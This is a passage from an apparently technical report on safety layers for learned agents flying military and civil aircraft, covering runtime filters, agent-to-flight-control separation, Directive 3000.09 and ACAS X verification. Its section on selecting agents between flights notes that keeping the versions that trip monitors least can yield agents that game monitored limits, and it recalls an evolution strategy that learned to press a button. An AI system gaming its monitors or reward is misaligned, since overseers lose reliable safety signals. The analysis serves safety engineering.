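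Other filters change the agent's inputs. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes one for small drones with unreliable satellite positioning. It gives a fixed policy a worst-case picture of the surrounding traffic, which makes the drone slow down earlier and more often.

An agent that has never trained with a filter may also keep giving a command that the filter blocks. Oh and colleagues warn that this can make the system oscillate, much as the X-62A bobbed at its altitude floor while the pilot kept pushing down.

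A good safety layer can also hide an agent's poor performance. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (Sayyed and Sinha, 2026) combines a learned policy with a conventional control law to bring a simulated F-18 out of a spin. The control law steadied the aircraft even when the policy was only partly trained. Fully trained policies recovered faster and broke fewer constraints, but a test that checked only for recovery might have passed both partly and fully trained policies.

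An agent that is frozen during each flight is still being trained if engineers change it between flights, as the X-62A's developers did almost daily. If they train it on flight data, they have to choose how to score the moments when the safety system tripped. Even if they don't use flight data, repeatedly keeping the versions that trip the system least selects agents by their results, as the evolution strategy that learned to press the button did, only more slowly. A flight agent has no button to press, so this selection is more likely to produce an agent that stays just inside the monitored limits, even if those limits don't cover every danger. Testing each new version in simulation with the filter both on and off would show how much of its safe flying comes from the filter.

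## Operational fighters and combat drones in 2025 and 2026

Before 2025, almost all fighter flights by learned agents were on the X-62A, a one-of-a-kind research aircraft with safety trips that engineers had proved decades earlier. In 2025 and 2026, agents also flew ordinary fighters in the United States and Sweden, and the US Air Force ordered two types of uncrewed combat jet. None of these aircraft began as a research aircraft, so their builders needed another way to stop an agent's mistakes from affecting the systems that keep the aircraft flying.

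### An F-16 with a switch

VENOM, short for Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model, is a joint programme of the Air Force and DARPA that modifies ordinary F-16s so that AI agents can fly them. The modified jets first flew in June 2026 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, according to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). Those flights checked that the aircraft still worked safely with the new equipment. In July an agent took control in the air while a pilot in the cockpit monitored it.

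The VENOM Autonomy Kit connects to the jet's flight controls and mission systems, and the pilot flips a switch to change between human and agent control (DARPA, 2026). Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School during the X-62A dogfights and later managed the programme at DARPA, said the kit works "without changing the jet's core software".

Leaving that software alone should save a great deal of testing. With the agent off, the jet should fly like any other F-16, so decades of experience with the aircraft still apply. The team then has to show that the kit does not disturb the original system and that it stops sending commands when the pilot flips the switch. If it kept sending them, the switch would not work, even if the original software were sound.

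A VENOM pilot may have a harder job than the X-62A's safety pilot. The X-62A also carries a second person, who loads the agents, while the Air Force describes a test pilot flying a VENOM jet alone. The announcements also don't mention automatic trips like the X-62A's. The VENOM jets may well have some, but if they don't, switching off the agent in time depends on the pilot's reactions. In the invented dive used earlier for the X-62A, a pilot who took three seconds to notice the problem and flip the switch would lose 300 metres of altitude before starting a recovery that takes another 380.

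DARPA next plans to use the VENOM jets for combat beyond visual range, with several aircraft at once. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026) reports that agents now routinely fly close-range mock dogfights. Collisions are less of a concern at long range, because two jets 50 kilometres apart and closing at 600 metres per second have 83 seconds before they meet. An agent is more likely to fail by chasing the wrong aircraft or shooting at the wrong moment, and limits on speed, altitude or load factor will not prevent these errors.

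### Two companies' agents on the Gripen E

Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen E fighter, has flown agents in long-range combat scenarios. The first was Centaur, made by the defence company Helsing. RBC-Ukraine's *Saab протестировала собственные ИИ-агенты в управлении истребителем Gripen E* dates Centaur's first three flights to June 2025 and says Sweden's defence procurement agency paid for the project. FlightGlobal's *Saab hails AI agent trial as BVR game-changer for Gripen E* reports that Saab claimed a world first. The claim is plausible for a fighter in ordinary service, but the Air Force Research Laboratory had flown agents from a programme for long-range combat on the X-62A in December 2022.

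On November 3, 2026, Saab announced that it had also flown its own agents. According to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026), the agents trained for millions of simulated hours against defined objectives before they controlled the Gripen. NewsInfo's *Шведский Saab вывел ИИ за пределы симуляций* adds that Saab had worked on them for two years, and that it tests agents in difficult conditions, including jamming, before installing them. In the flight trials, an agent also practised suppressing enemy air defences. None of these accounts gives the number of flights, how often a pilot took control, or how the agents performed against human opponents.

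Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, says in Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen* that a one-hour simulated exercise on a new Swedish supercomputer can generate as much data as a billion flight hours. This data is weak evidence of safety because it has the same gaps as the simulator. Nilsson also said that turning successful flights into a dependable capability was the harder question. Even so, Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that Saab expects operational testing or use within months.

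### Keeping the agent apart from the flight controls

Saab could use an ordinary Gripen E for these trials because of the aircraft's software design, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. In this kind of design, flight-critical software keeps the aircraft stable and turns commands into movements of the control surfaces. Mission software, which includes the agent, handles sensors, tactics and weapons. The two have separate memory and processing time, and exchange messages in a fixed format. Engineers can therefore replace an agent without repeating every test of the flight controls.

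The mission software on the Air Force's new combat drones follows a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, so that one company's agent can run on another company's aircraft. Defense One's *General Atomics pauses drone wingman flight tests after crash* reports that by early 2026 RTX Collins's software was running on General Atomics' drone and Shield AI's on Anduril's. Anduril also switched between Shield AI's mission software and its own in mid-air, which is much less risky when a separate program keeps the aircraft stable during the switch.

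Separating the agent from the flight controls works best against software failures. If the agent's program crashes or tries to take too much memory, the flight controls keep working. They also need a time limit, so that if the agent stops sending commands, they level the wings or enter a holding pattern. Otherwise, if the last command was a 45-degree bank, the aircraft could hold it and circle until it ran out of fuel.

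An agent can work properly and still choose a bad plan. Suppose two drones are flying side by side at 200 metres per second, 500 metres apart, and one agent chooses a heading 20 degrees towards the other drone. Every heading is a valid command, so the flight controls carry it out. About seven seconds after settling on the new heading, the drone crosses the other's track less than 100 metres behind it.

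The protection also depends on which commands the agent may send. If it can command only a heading, an altitude and a speed, the flight-critical software chooses the bank and load factor, and the agent can hardly stall the aircraft. An agent that has to manoeuvre violently, for example to dodge a missile, has less protection because it needs something closer to a stick and throttle, which lets it produce the dangerous combinations of inputs that worried the XQ-58A team.

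Finally, the separation does not help when the fault is in the flight-critical software. In its first year of flying, General Atomics' YFQ-42A drone had an accident caused by such a fault, a few months after an agent made a bad turn in a test.

### The turn that Search stopped

The YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A belong to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is meant to give crewed fighters uncrewed companions. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A in October, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. That autumn, Search was the pilot who would override the agent if necessary. Search writes that a single keystroke changed the job from pilot to "something like a dog handler".

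On the first flight of the shared autonomy software, presumably in a YFQ-42A, the agent's main task was to stay inside an area on the map. During that flight, Search used a pre-planned heading to correct an inappropriate turn.

The direction of a turn matters even in such a simple task. At 150 metres per second in a 30-degree bank, an aircraft turns with a radius of about 4 kilometres, so it needs about 8 kilometres to one side to reverse course. Suppose it is approaching the northern edge of its area, with the eastern edge 5 kilometres to its right and the western edge 20 kilometres to its left (invented distances). A left turn keeps it inside the area, but a right turn takes it over the eastern edge. Both turns are equally gentle, so limits on bank and load factor can't block one without blocking the other.

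In the middle of a large area, left and right turns score the same under an objective that only rewards staying inside, so a tiny difference in the inputs may decide which way the aircraft goes. An engineer writing an autopilot would settle this with a rule, such as always turning left, and everyone on the test would know it. Search doesn't report which way the agent turned or whether it would have left the area.

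People provided the protection in this case. Search was ready to take over, a system expert was on call, and the team had prepared a safe heading. Search points out that combat missions won't have these controlled conditions.

### Should operators treat a surprise as a fault?

Even so, Search argues that operators should expect surprises from agents and judge each one on its merits, and does not conclude that agents need stricter limits. Crews assume that unexpected behaviour from conventional software is a malfunction, because the aircraft shouldn't do anything that nobody programmed. In Search's view, that assumption fails for agents because the Air Force buys them to find solutions their operators hadn't thought of. Search writes that if the service won't allow agents that freedom, it should buy more remote-controlled drones and missiles.

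Operators would need help to judge whether an agent that surprises them "is smart or broken". Search reviewed the three volumes of manuals that Air Combat Command has drafted for the new drones and found no guidance on this. Search proposes a manual for supervising agents on any aircraft, which would rate tasks by how difficult they are for the agent. For example, an agent trained to support ground troops from a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to the same support mission in an irregular area. Simulators would show how reliable the agent is at each task, and operators would compare the day's conditions with those in training.

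The opposite view is based on how little an operator can find out in a few seconds. The operator may not be able to tell a clever turn from a faulty one until the faulty one ends badly. A pilot who has watched 50 unusual turns end well may also be slow to stop the next one.

The formula used earlier for automatic protections also applies to operators. If letting a faulty manoeuvre continue is 50 times as harmful as interrupting a good one, the operator should interrupt whenever the chance of a fault is above about 2 percent. That threshold is reasonable for a test flight, where an interruption wastes a few minutes and a missed fault may cause a collision. In combat, an interruption may mean losing the drone or the fight. If a missed fault is only twice as harmful as a needless interruption, the operator should interrupt only when the chance of a fault is above one in three.

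Treating surprise as a fault is therefore the better rule in testing, and Search followed it by stepping in. The interruption also did little harm, because the pre-planned heading took the aircraft somewhere safe while the team worked out what had happened. Search's rule makes more sense in combat, but applying it requires estimates of how often an agent's surprising behavior is a fault, and those will have to come largely from the same simulators that trained the agent.

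Neither rule works if the operator has no time to respond. Search describes a fighter pilot who, while chasing an enemy, can give an instruction only once every five minutes. If this pilot has four drones and each does something surprising every ten minutes, the pilot faces a surprise every two and a half minutes. That is twice as often as the pilot can respond, so the drones would need limits that work without the pilot.

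### When the radio link fails

An operator can't override anything once the radio link is gone. Conventional drones deal with this by following a fixed set of actions that people have approved in advance. A typical lost-link routine has four steps:

1. A timer starts when messages from the operator stop.
2. If the link does not return in time, the aircraft flies to a set altitude and a holding point.
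3. It circles there while its radio tries to reconnect.
4. When fuel runs low, it flies home and lands, or goes to an empty area and ends the flight.

The timer's length is a compromise. At 200 metres per second, a 30-second limit lets the aircraft travel 6 kilometres without supervision, but a two-second limit would send it to the holding point after every brief interruption.

The main advantage of the lost-link routine is that controllers and other pilots know where the aircraft will go and can keep clear of it, so the routine doesn't have to be the best response to each situation. An agent that chose its own response would remove that advantage when nobody could correct it. Without the link, the operator also can't disengage the agent, and a safety trip can't hand the aircraft to a remote pilot the way the XQ-58A's did. The routine therefore belongs in the flight-critical software, with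 authority over the agent.

If drones always fly home when they lose radio contact, an enemy could remove them from a fight by jamming their radios. One compromise is to let the agent continue for a set time inside a set area before the return routine takes over. The aircraft can enforce both limits without a radio. But if the enemy also jams satellite navigation, the aircraft may no longer be able to locate the boundary.

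### The crash of April 2026

An uncrewed jet's safety depends on its lost-link routines and backup controllers, which are conventional software. On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed after taking off from a company airport in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and YFQ-42A flights had resumed by May 21 after a joint review with the Air Force.

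General Atomics doesn't explain how the error brought the aircraft down, but such errors can lead to a stall. Stall speed grows with the square root of weight, so an aircraft 10 percent heavier than its autopilot assumes will stall at a speed about 5 percent higher. An aircraft has little speed or height to spare just after take-off.

The centre of gravity affects how firmly the aircraft resists changes in pitch. Engineers measure this with the static margin,

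$$\frac{x_{np} - x_{cg}}{c},$$

where $x_{cg}$ is the position of the centre of gravity, measured back from the front of the wing, and $c$ is the wing's average width from front to back. The neutral point, $x_{np}$, is the position at which the aircraft would stop resisting. Suppose the neutral point is at 40 percent of the wing's width, the autopilot assumes a centre of gravity at 30 percent, and the true figure is 35. The real margin is then 5 percent instead of 10, so each elevator movement changes the angle of attack by about twice as much as the autopilot expects. Its corrections may overshoot, which is dangerous near a stall. Combat drones are especially exposed to this problem because their balance shifts as they burn fuel and changes suddenly when they release a missile.

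The accident shows that an aircraft's conventional automation can be dangerous, not just its agent. Separating the two kinds of software would not have helped, because the fault was in the conventional automation, the part treated as trusted. Runtime assurance might not have helped either. A monitor using the same wrong weight could miscalculate which recoveries were possible, and the backup controller might have to fly them through the same faulty autopilot.

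One crash can't show that conventional software is more dangerous than agents. People or conventional autopilots have usually handled take-offs, so agents have had few chances to crash during them. Conventional software was also easier to repair, because engineers traced the accident to a particular calculation and changed it within weeks. They would probably have had to retrain an agent and test it again.

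On the day of the crash, a General Atomics spokesman said in the company's *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended". That may be true of measures to protect people on the ground, but any safeguard meant to save the aircraft failed.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the U.S. Department of Defense's main policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. What that judgment involves depends on who selects the target.

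A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not every aircraft of a certain type. An *autonomous* weapon can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the approvals when there is an urgent military need.

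Search expects that agents could one day fly the new drones from engine start to the return to base, but without selecting targets or using weapons. Under the directive, such a drone would be semi-autonomous however much of the flying the agent did, so it would not need the senior approvals. Under the same definitions, a semi-autonomous drone that lost its link could still attack a target that an operator had already selected, but one designed to choose a new target after losing the link would count as an autonomous weapon.

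The directive also requires a weapon to finish each engagement within a period and an area that match the operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Without a radio link, it can only end the engagement. The directive gives no figures for these limits, so commanders and designers have to set them.

Under the directive, testing must be realistic, include opponents who adapt, and look for unanticipated behaviour. When engineers change the software after its first operational tests, they must check that critical safety features still work. This could conflict with the pace developers want. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* reports that Shield AI expects the Air Force eventually to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. These updates would comply only if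 the required tests could also be done overnight, which is probably possible only for automated tests. Rebecca Wasser of Bloomberg Economics told Defense One after the April crash that the department had already relaxed some operational testing standards.

The directive is mainly about the use of force and does not apply to unarmed platforms. The failures it requires designers to minimise are unintended engagements, so it has little bearing on a wrong turn or a crash after take-off, which are matters for flight testing and airworthiness. It also requires weapons to "function as anticipated". This conflicts less with Search's view that surprises are welcome than it seems to, because an unexpected patrol route is not an unintended attack. Search argues that the directive is the wrong place for detailed rules about agents.

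A revision may change some of this. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline was September 3, but it isn't clear whether the department has issued a new text. Under the memorandum, no company should be able to disable an AI system that US forces depend on, so a software supplier could not keep its own cut-off.

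Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid update could weaken the directive's safeguards, including limits on a weapon's operating area and the ability to stop it. Gallego warned of attacks on friendly forces and civilians. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions without replacing them.

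Military doctrine is also moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports on targeting guidance from April 2026 that describes future systems in which AI starts actions while humans monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The two statements are compatible because the official was describing present systems.

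### The programme in December 2026

Despite the crash, the Air Force awarded production contracts for both drones in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule, and dropped the "Y" that marks a prototype from their names. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that six companies may compete to supply the mission software. Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI are in the first of two six-month rounds, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only for software that gives its crews a useful combat capability.

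At the time, the Air Force planned to buy more than 150 of the drones by the end of the decade. By September it wanted a larger fleet, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. That month it also received an FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, Singsit (2026) reports in *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*. General Atomics says in *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) that it is building the aircraft with its own money while the government works out its funding plans.

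On October 26, several of the drones flew in formation under Shield AI's Hivemind software and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. UA.News reported that Shield AI did not say how many drones took part or which types they were.

Both types have also fired missiles, the YFQ-44A in July and the YFQ-42A in November. The YFQ-42A launched an AIM-120 from an internal bay at a virtual target. Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026) reports that earlier flights with inert weapons tested the aircraft's handling and response to operator commands. General Atomics doesn't say whether an agent was flying during the launch, so the test is stronger evidence about the weapon and its bay than about the agent. Both types are due to take part in the Air Force's Emerald Flag exercise in December.

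## ACAS X: civil collision avoidance computed from a cost function

Search calls for combat drones that find solutions nobody has thought of. In civil aviation, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Its behaviour also comes from an objective, but its engineers can look up every answer before takeoff. A computer on the ground works out the best advice for millions of situations and stores it in a table, which the aircraft only has to read.

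### The rules it replaces

ACAS X is the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which at least 25,000 aircraft carry, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025). When two aircraft get too close, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how it chooses one:

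1. It projects both aircraft along straight lines to estimate when they will be closest and how far apart they will be.
2. If both numbers are small, it works out a standard climb and a standard descent. It assumes that the pilot responds after five seconds with an acceleration of a quarter of a g.
3. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest climb or descent that gives enough.

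Engineers added many more rules for noisy sensors, slow pilots and encounters with several aircraft. Even so, the rules failed over Überlingen, Germany, on July 1, 2002. TCAS issued a climb advisory to a Tupolev airliner and a descend advisory to a Boeing 757. A controller who did not know about the advisories told the Tupolev's pilot to descend, and the pilot obeyed the controller. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

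TCAS could have prevented this by reversing the Boeing's advisory to a climb. But the version then in use did not reverse an advisory if the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, lists eight similar cases in European airspace over the following five years. The next version has a rule that allows a reversal in this situation, but only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the closest approach. Each new rule has to work alongside all the old ones, which helps explain why *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) calls the logic difficult to modify.

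### A cost for every outcome

ACAS X replaces most of these rules with a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices with uncertain results. Each state is a possible situation, including the positions and speeds of both aircraft, and there may be as many as 10 million states. The actions are the advisories, including no advisory. For each state and action, a model gives the probability of every state that could follow, since the pilot may respond quickly or slowly and the other aircraft may level off.

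Engineers then assign a very large cost to a near mid-air collision and a small one to issuing an advisory. They add further costs for reversing an advisory and for demanding a faster climb or descent.

These correspond to a learned agent's state, action and reward, but the ACAS X model is explicit and small enough for a computer to calculate the best policy without trial and error.

### Working backwards from a collision

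The calculation, called dynamic programming, starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet and works backwards. If $V_n(s)$ is the lowest expected cost from state $s$ with $n$ steps left, then

$$V_n(s) = \min_a \Bigl[\,c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{n-1}(s')\Bigr].$$

The computer adds the cost of each action to the average cost of the states that may follow, and keeps the cheapest action.

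A small example with invented figures shows how the costs shape the advice. Suppose altitude is divided into bands, and a collision, which costs 10,000, happens if both aircraft are in the same band when they meet. At each step, an aircraft without an advisory has an 80 percent chance of staying in its band, a 10 percent chance of drifting up one band and a 10 percent chance of drifting down one. With a climb advisory, it has a 90 percent chance of going up one band and otherwise stays where it is. Each step with an advisory costs 100.

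With one step left and both aircraft in the same band, doing nothing has an expected cost of $0.8 \times 10{,}000 = 8{,}000$. Climbing has an expected cost of $100 + 0.1 \times 10{,}000 = 1{,}100$, so the best advice is to climb. If the aircraft is one band above the other, the expected cost of doing nothing is 1,000, while the expected cost of climbing is only 100 because a climb from there can't end in a collision. If it is two bands above, the expected cost of doing nothing is zero.

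Now go back one more step, with the aircraft one band above. Waiting costs

$$0.8 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 1{,}100 + 0.1 \times 0 = 190,$$

and climbing at once costs $100 + 0.1 \times 100 = 110$. The computer writes "climb" in this entry of the table. If the engineers raise the cost of an advisory, the entry changes:

| Cost of an advisory | Wait one step | Climb now | Table entry |
|---|---|---|---|
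| 100 | 190 | 110 | Climb |
| 500 | 550 | 550 | Either |
| 600 | 640 | 660 | Wait |

Waiting reduces the average number of steps with an advisory from 1.1 to 0.9, because the aircraft sometimes drifts clear on its own. It also raises the chance of a collision from zero to 1 percent, because the aircraft may drift into the other's band and then fail to climb. Each table is optimal for its own costs, so the engineers are responsible for choosing between them.

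In 2012 the real calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted slices of a simplified version and found that when two aircraft were at nearly the same altitude, it sometimes delayed an advisory until it was clearer which would end up higher. TCAS has no such delay, and the behavior surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The researchers found the delay in a diagram on the ground, whereas Search found the drone's wrong turn in the air.

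The same plots show that a table computed correctly from its model can still give poor advice if the model's assumptions are unrealistic. The simplified table gave no advisory in the last five seconds before a possible collision because its model assumed that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond. A pilot who responded in three seconds might still have avoided the collision, so the full model assigns some probability to a wide range of delays.

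In flight, ACAS X takes new sensor measurements every second and estimates how likely the aircraft are to be in each of several nearby states. It uses these probabilities to combine the matching entries in the table and choose an advisory. The table stays the same throughout the flight. Engineers can change the system's behaviour by computing and uploading a new table, without changing any code.

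### Tuning the costs against simulated traffic

Most TCAS advisories in the United States happen during normal, safe flying. Just over half come from aircraft passing 500 feet above or below each other in good visibility. The designers of ACAS X therefore wanted fewer advisories as well as fewer collisions. These two aims conflict in the example above.

They tested each version of the table on radar recordings of more than 100,000 encounters that had set off TCAS, and on artificial encounters from a statistical model of US airspace. They also simulated special procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways, and very unlikely encounters that are hard to resolve. Experts compared the results with those of TCAS and decided what to change. After six rounds, ACAS X had a collision risk 47 percent lower than that of TCAS and issued 40 percent fewer advisories. (The article also says that safety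 improved by 54 percent, but that seems to be the share of the risk that remained.)

Later evaluations found a smaller gain in safety. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) puts the reduction in near mid-air collisions at about 20 percent. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), which used simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, gives 16 to 24 percent when pilots follow their advisories, and about 60 percent fewer advisories. The ACAS X versions and traffic models differ from those of 2012, so it isn't clear how much of the change comes from the table itself.

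When one pilot ignored an advisory, as at Überlingen, the European gain rose to about 47 percent. TCAS needed a special rule for that case, and ACAS Xa, the airliner version, handles it much better.

ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS in some respects. It issued an advisory in 85 percent of very close encounters, compared with 97 percent for TCAS, although EUROCONTROL found that this did not reduce safety in simulation. TCAS was also slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. SESAR JU's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note*, which evaluated an earlier version, warned that ACAS Xa could reverse an advisory three times in one encounter, and that pilots would find this stressful and might not obey.

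All these percentages come from simulation. The FAA planned its first flight test for 2013, with the new logic running on existing TCAS hardware so that any difference would come from the logic alone. It later organised a flight trial of the thirteenth version. Near-collisions are too rare for such flights to measure a 20 percent change in collision risk, but the flights can show that the software works on board and that pilots accept its advice.

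### Approved, but hardly used

ACAS Xa became an acceptable alternative to the latest TCAS under international standards in November 2022 and in European airspace in March 2025. The International Federation of Airworthiness writes that ACAS Xa is already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft. But AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that no systems had yet been deployed in Europe and that they were unlikely to enter service before the 2030s. The manufacturer ACSS told AIN that it expected airliners to adopt ACAS Xa between 2035 and 2040, because US rules require it only on entirely new aircraft designs.

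A January 2025 collision over the Potomac River in Washington killed 67 people and has increased pressure to move faster. The NTSB wants ACAS X on new and existing airliners. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed in principle on November 17, 2026, to require receivers that show pilots the traffic around them, but Congress has not yet passed the law.

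ACAS Xa would not have told the airliner's pilots how to avoid that collision. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* quotes an FAA manager as saying that both TCAS and ACAS Xa would have given only a traffic alert, because both suppress resolution advisories at low altitude. This fixed rule applies whatever ACAS Xa's optimised table would advise. In the same simulations, ACAS Xr, a prototype for helicopters, would have warned the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before the collision. The draft standard for ACAS Xr went out for comment in March 2026, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026).

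ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. Its 2020 standard includes an option for the aircraft to carry out the advisories automatically. ACSS plans to certify ACAS Xu equipment in 2027.

### Forty-five networks in place of a table

An early ACAS Xu table for horizontal turns took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft computers with little memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce it. *Reluplex* (2017) describes 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. These networks are a research version. According to GlobalSpec, the published standard specifies ACAS Xu at the level of its algorithms.

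Each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation has its own network. Each network takes as inputs the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has 300 artificial neurons in six layers and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

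Engineers had earlier tested ACAS X in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Such tests can't rule out a bad output from a network, because its inputs vary continuously and a fault could lie between any two tested inputs.

### How Reluplex searches every input

Each neuron in these networks outputs $\max(0, x)$, where $x$ is a weighted sum of its inputs. It is either off, outputting zero, or on, outputting $x$. If engineers knew which neurons were on, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But 300 neurons have $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off, or about $10^{90}$.

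Reluplex avoids trying most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems that is unrelated to the Simplex arrangement for backup controllers. It can temporarily violate the neurons' on-off rule and fix the violations later. In the paper's example, Reluplex checks whether a tiny network that adds $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$ can output 0.5 or more for an input between 0 and 1.

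1. The program sets the output to 0.5. To make the sum add up, it also sets the first neuron's output to 0.5.
2. The first neuron's input is still 0, which breaks the rule, so the program raises it to 0.5.
3. That input equals $x$, so $x$ must be 0.5. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0, as it should.

All the values now fit, so the program has found an answer without trying both settings of either neuron. It tries both settings of a neuron only after five repairs. On the ACAS Xu networks, trying both settings for about 10 percent of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

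To prove a property, the researchers use the program to search for an input that violates it. If no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the range. If the program finds one, engineers can inspect this counterexample.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
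| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| 3 and 4. If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Each proved for 42 networks |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within a particular region | Each proved for the one network tested |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested |
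| 8. With a large vertical separation after a "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by the one network tested |

The researchers later decided that the behaviour behind the 35 violations of property 2 was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the other aircraft is far away. The fault was therefore in the property. When a verifier finds a violation, a person still has to decide whether to change the network or the property.

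The counterexample to property 8 took about 11 hours to find, and the proofs of property 1 took about 110 hours in total. The program used rounded arithmetic for speed. It checked for accumulated errors and corrected them, but *Reluplex* acknowledges that this does not strictly guarantee that the proofs are correct.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Verification has since become much faster. Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses the 45 networks and ten properties as a benchmark, but allows 116 seconds for each of 186 checks.

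*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that one of these networks violates property 2. The bounds are more useful than a counterexample alone, since a fault that affects one input in a billion may matter less than one that affects one in ten. However, they depend on the assumed distribution of inputs. *Prophecy* (2025) extracts rules from the values of a network's neurons to describe when it gives each advisory, which partly restores the readability of rule-based collision avoidance.

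These methods check one advisory at a time, but an encounter involves many. A network might give reasonable advice every second and still cause a collision, for example by switching between left and right. Closed-loop verification therefore includes the movement of the aircraft. A program divides the possible states into small cells and finds every advisory the network could give in each one. It then calculates every cell the aircraft could reach by the next decision, and repeats this to the end of the encounter. If no reachable cell contains a collision, the network is safe under the assumed limits on how the aircraft move.

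The number of possible positions grows quickly. After ten seconds, an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second and turning at 2 to 4 degrees per second may be anywhere from about 350 to 670 metres to the side of its original track. The other aircraft has its own range of positions, and the proof has to cover every combination. The survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) cites work on this problem from 2019, including *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

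### Network, table, model and traffic

Confidence in a neural version of ACAS Xu depends on three separate claims: the network matches the table, the table is optimal for the model, and the model matches real traffic.

Because the table is finite, a computer can test whether the network matches it by comparing the two at every entry. Between entries, the table has no stored answer to compare, and the network's smooth output may even be better than the table's. The Reluplex proofs show only that the networks' advice meets certain requirements, and a network could meet all ten while disagreeing with the table elsewhere.

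Dynamic programming makes the table optimal only for the model, the chosen costs and a simplified set of states. Sensor errors add another approximation, because the aircraft has to combine table entries when its exact state is uncertain. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) used formal probabilistic methods to examine ACAS X beyond what simulations could show, on tasks agreed with its developers.

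Whether the model matches real traffic is the hardest thing to establish. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS on parallel approaches, because its model did not include such approaches. Checking the table against the model could not have found this problem. The standards now include an optional mode, ACAS Xo, which lets pilots mark an aircraft on a parallel approach so that the system treats it differently.

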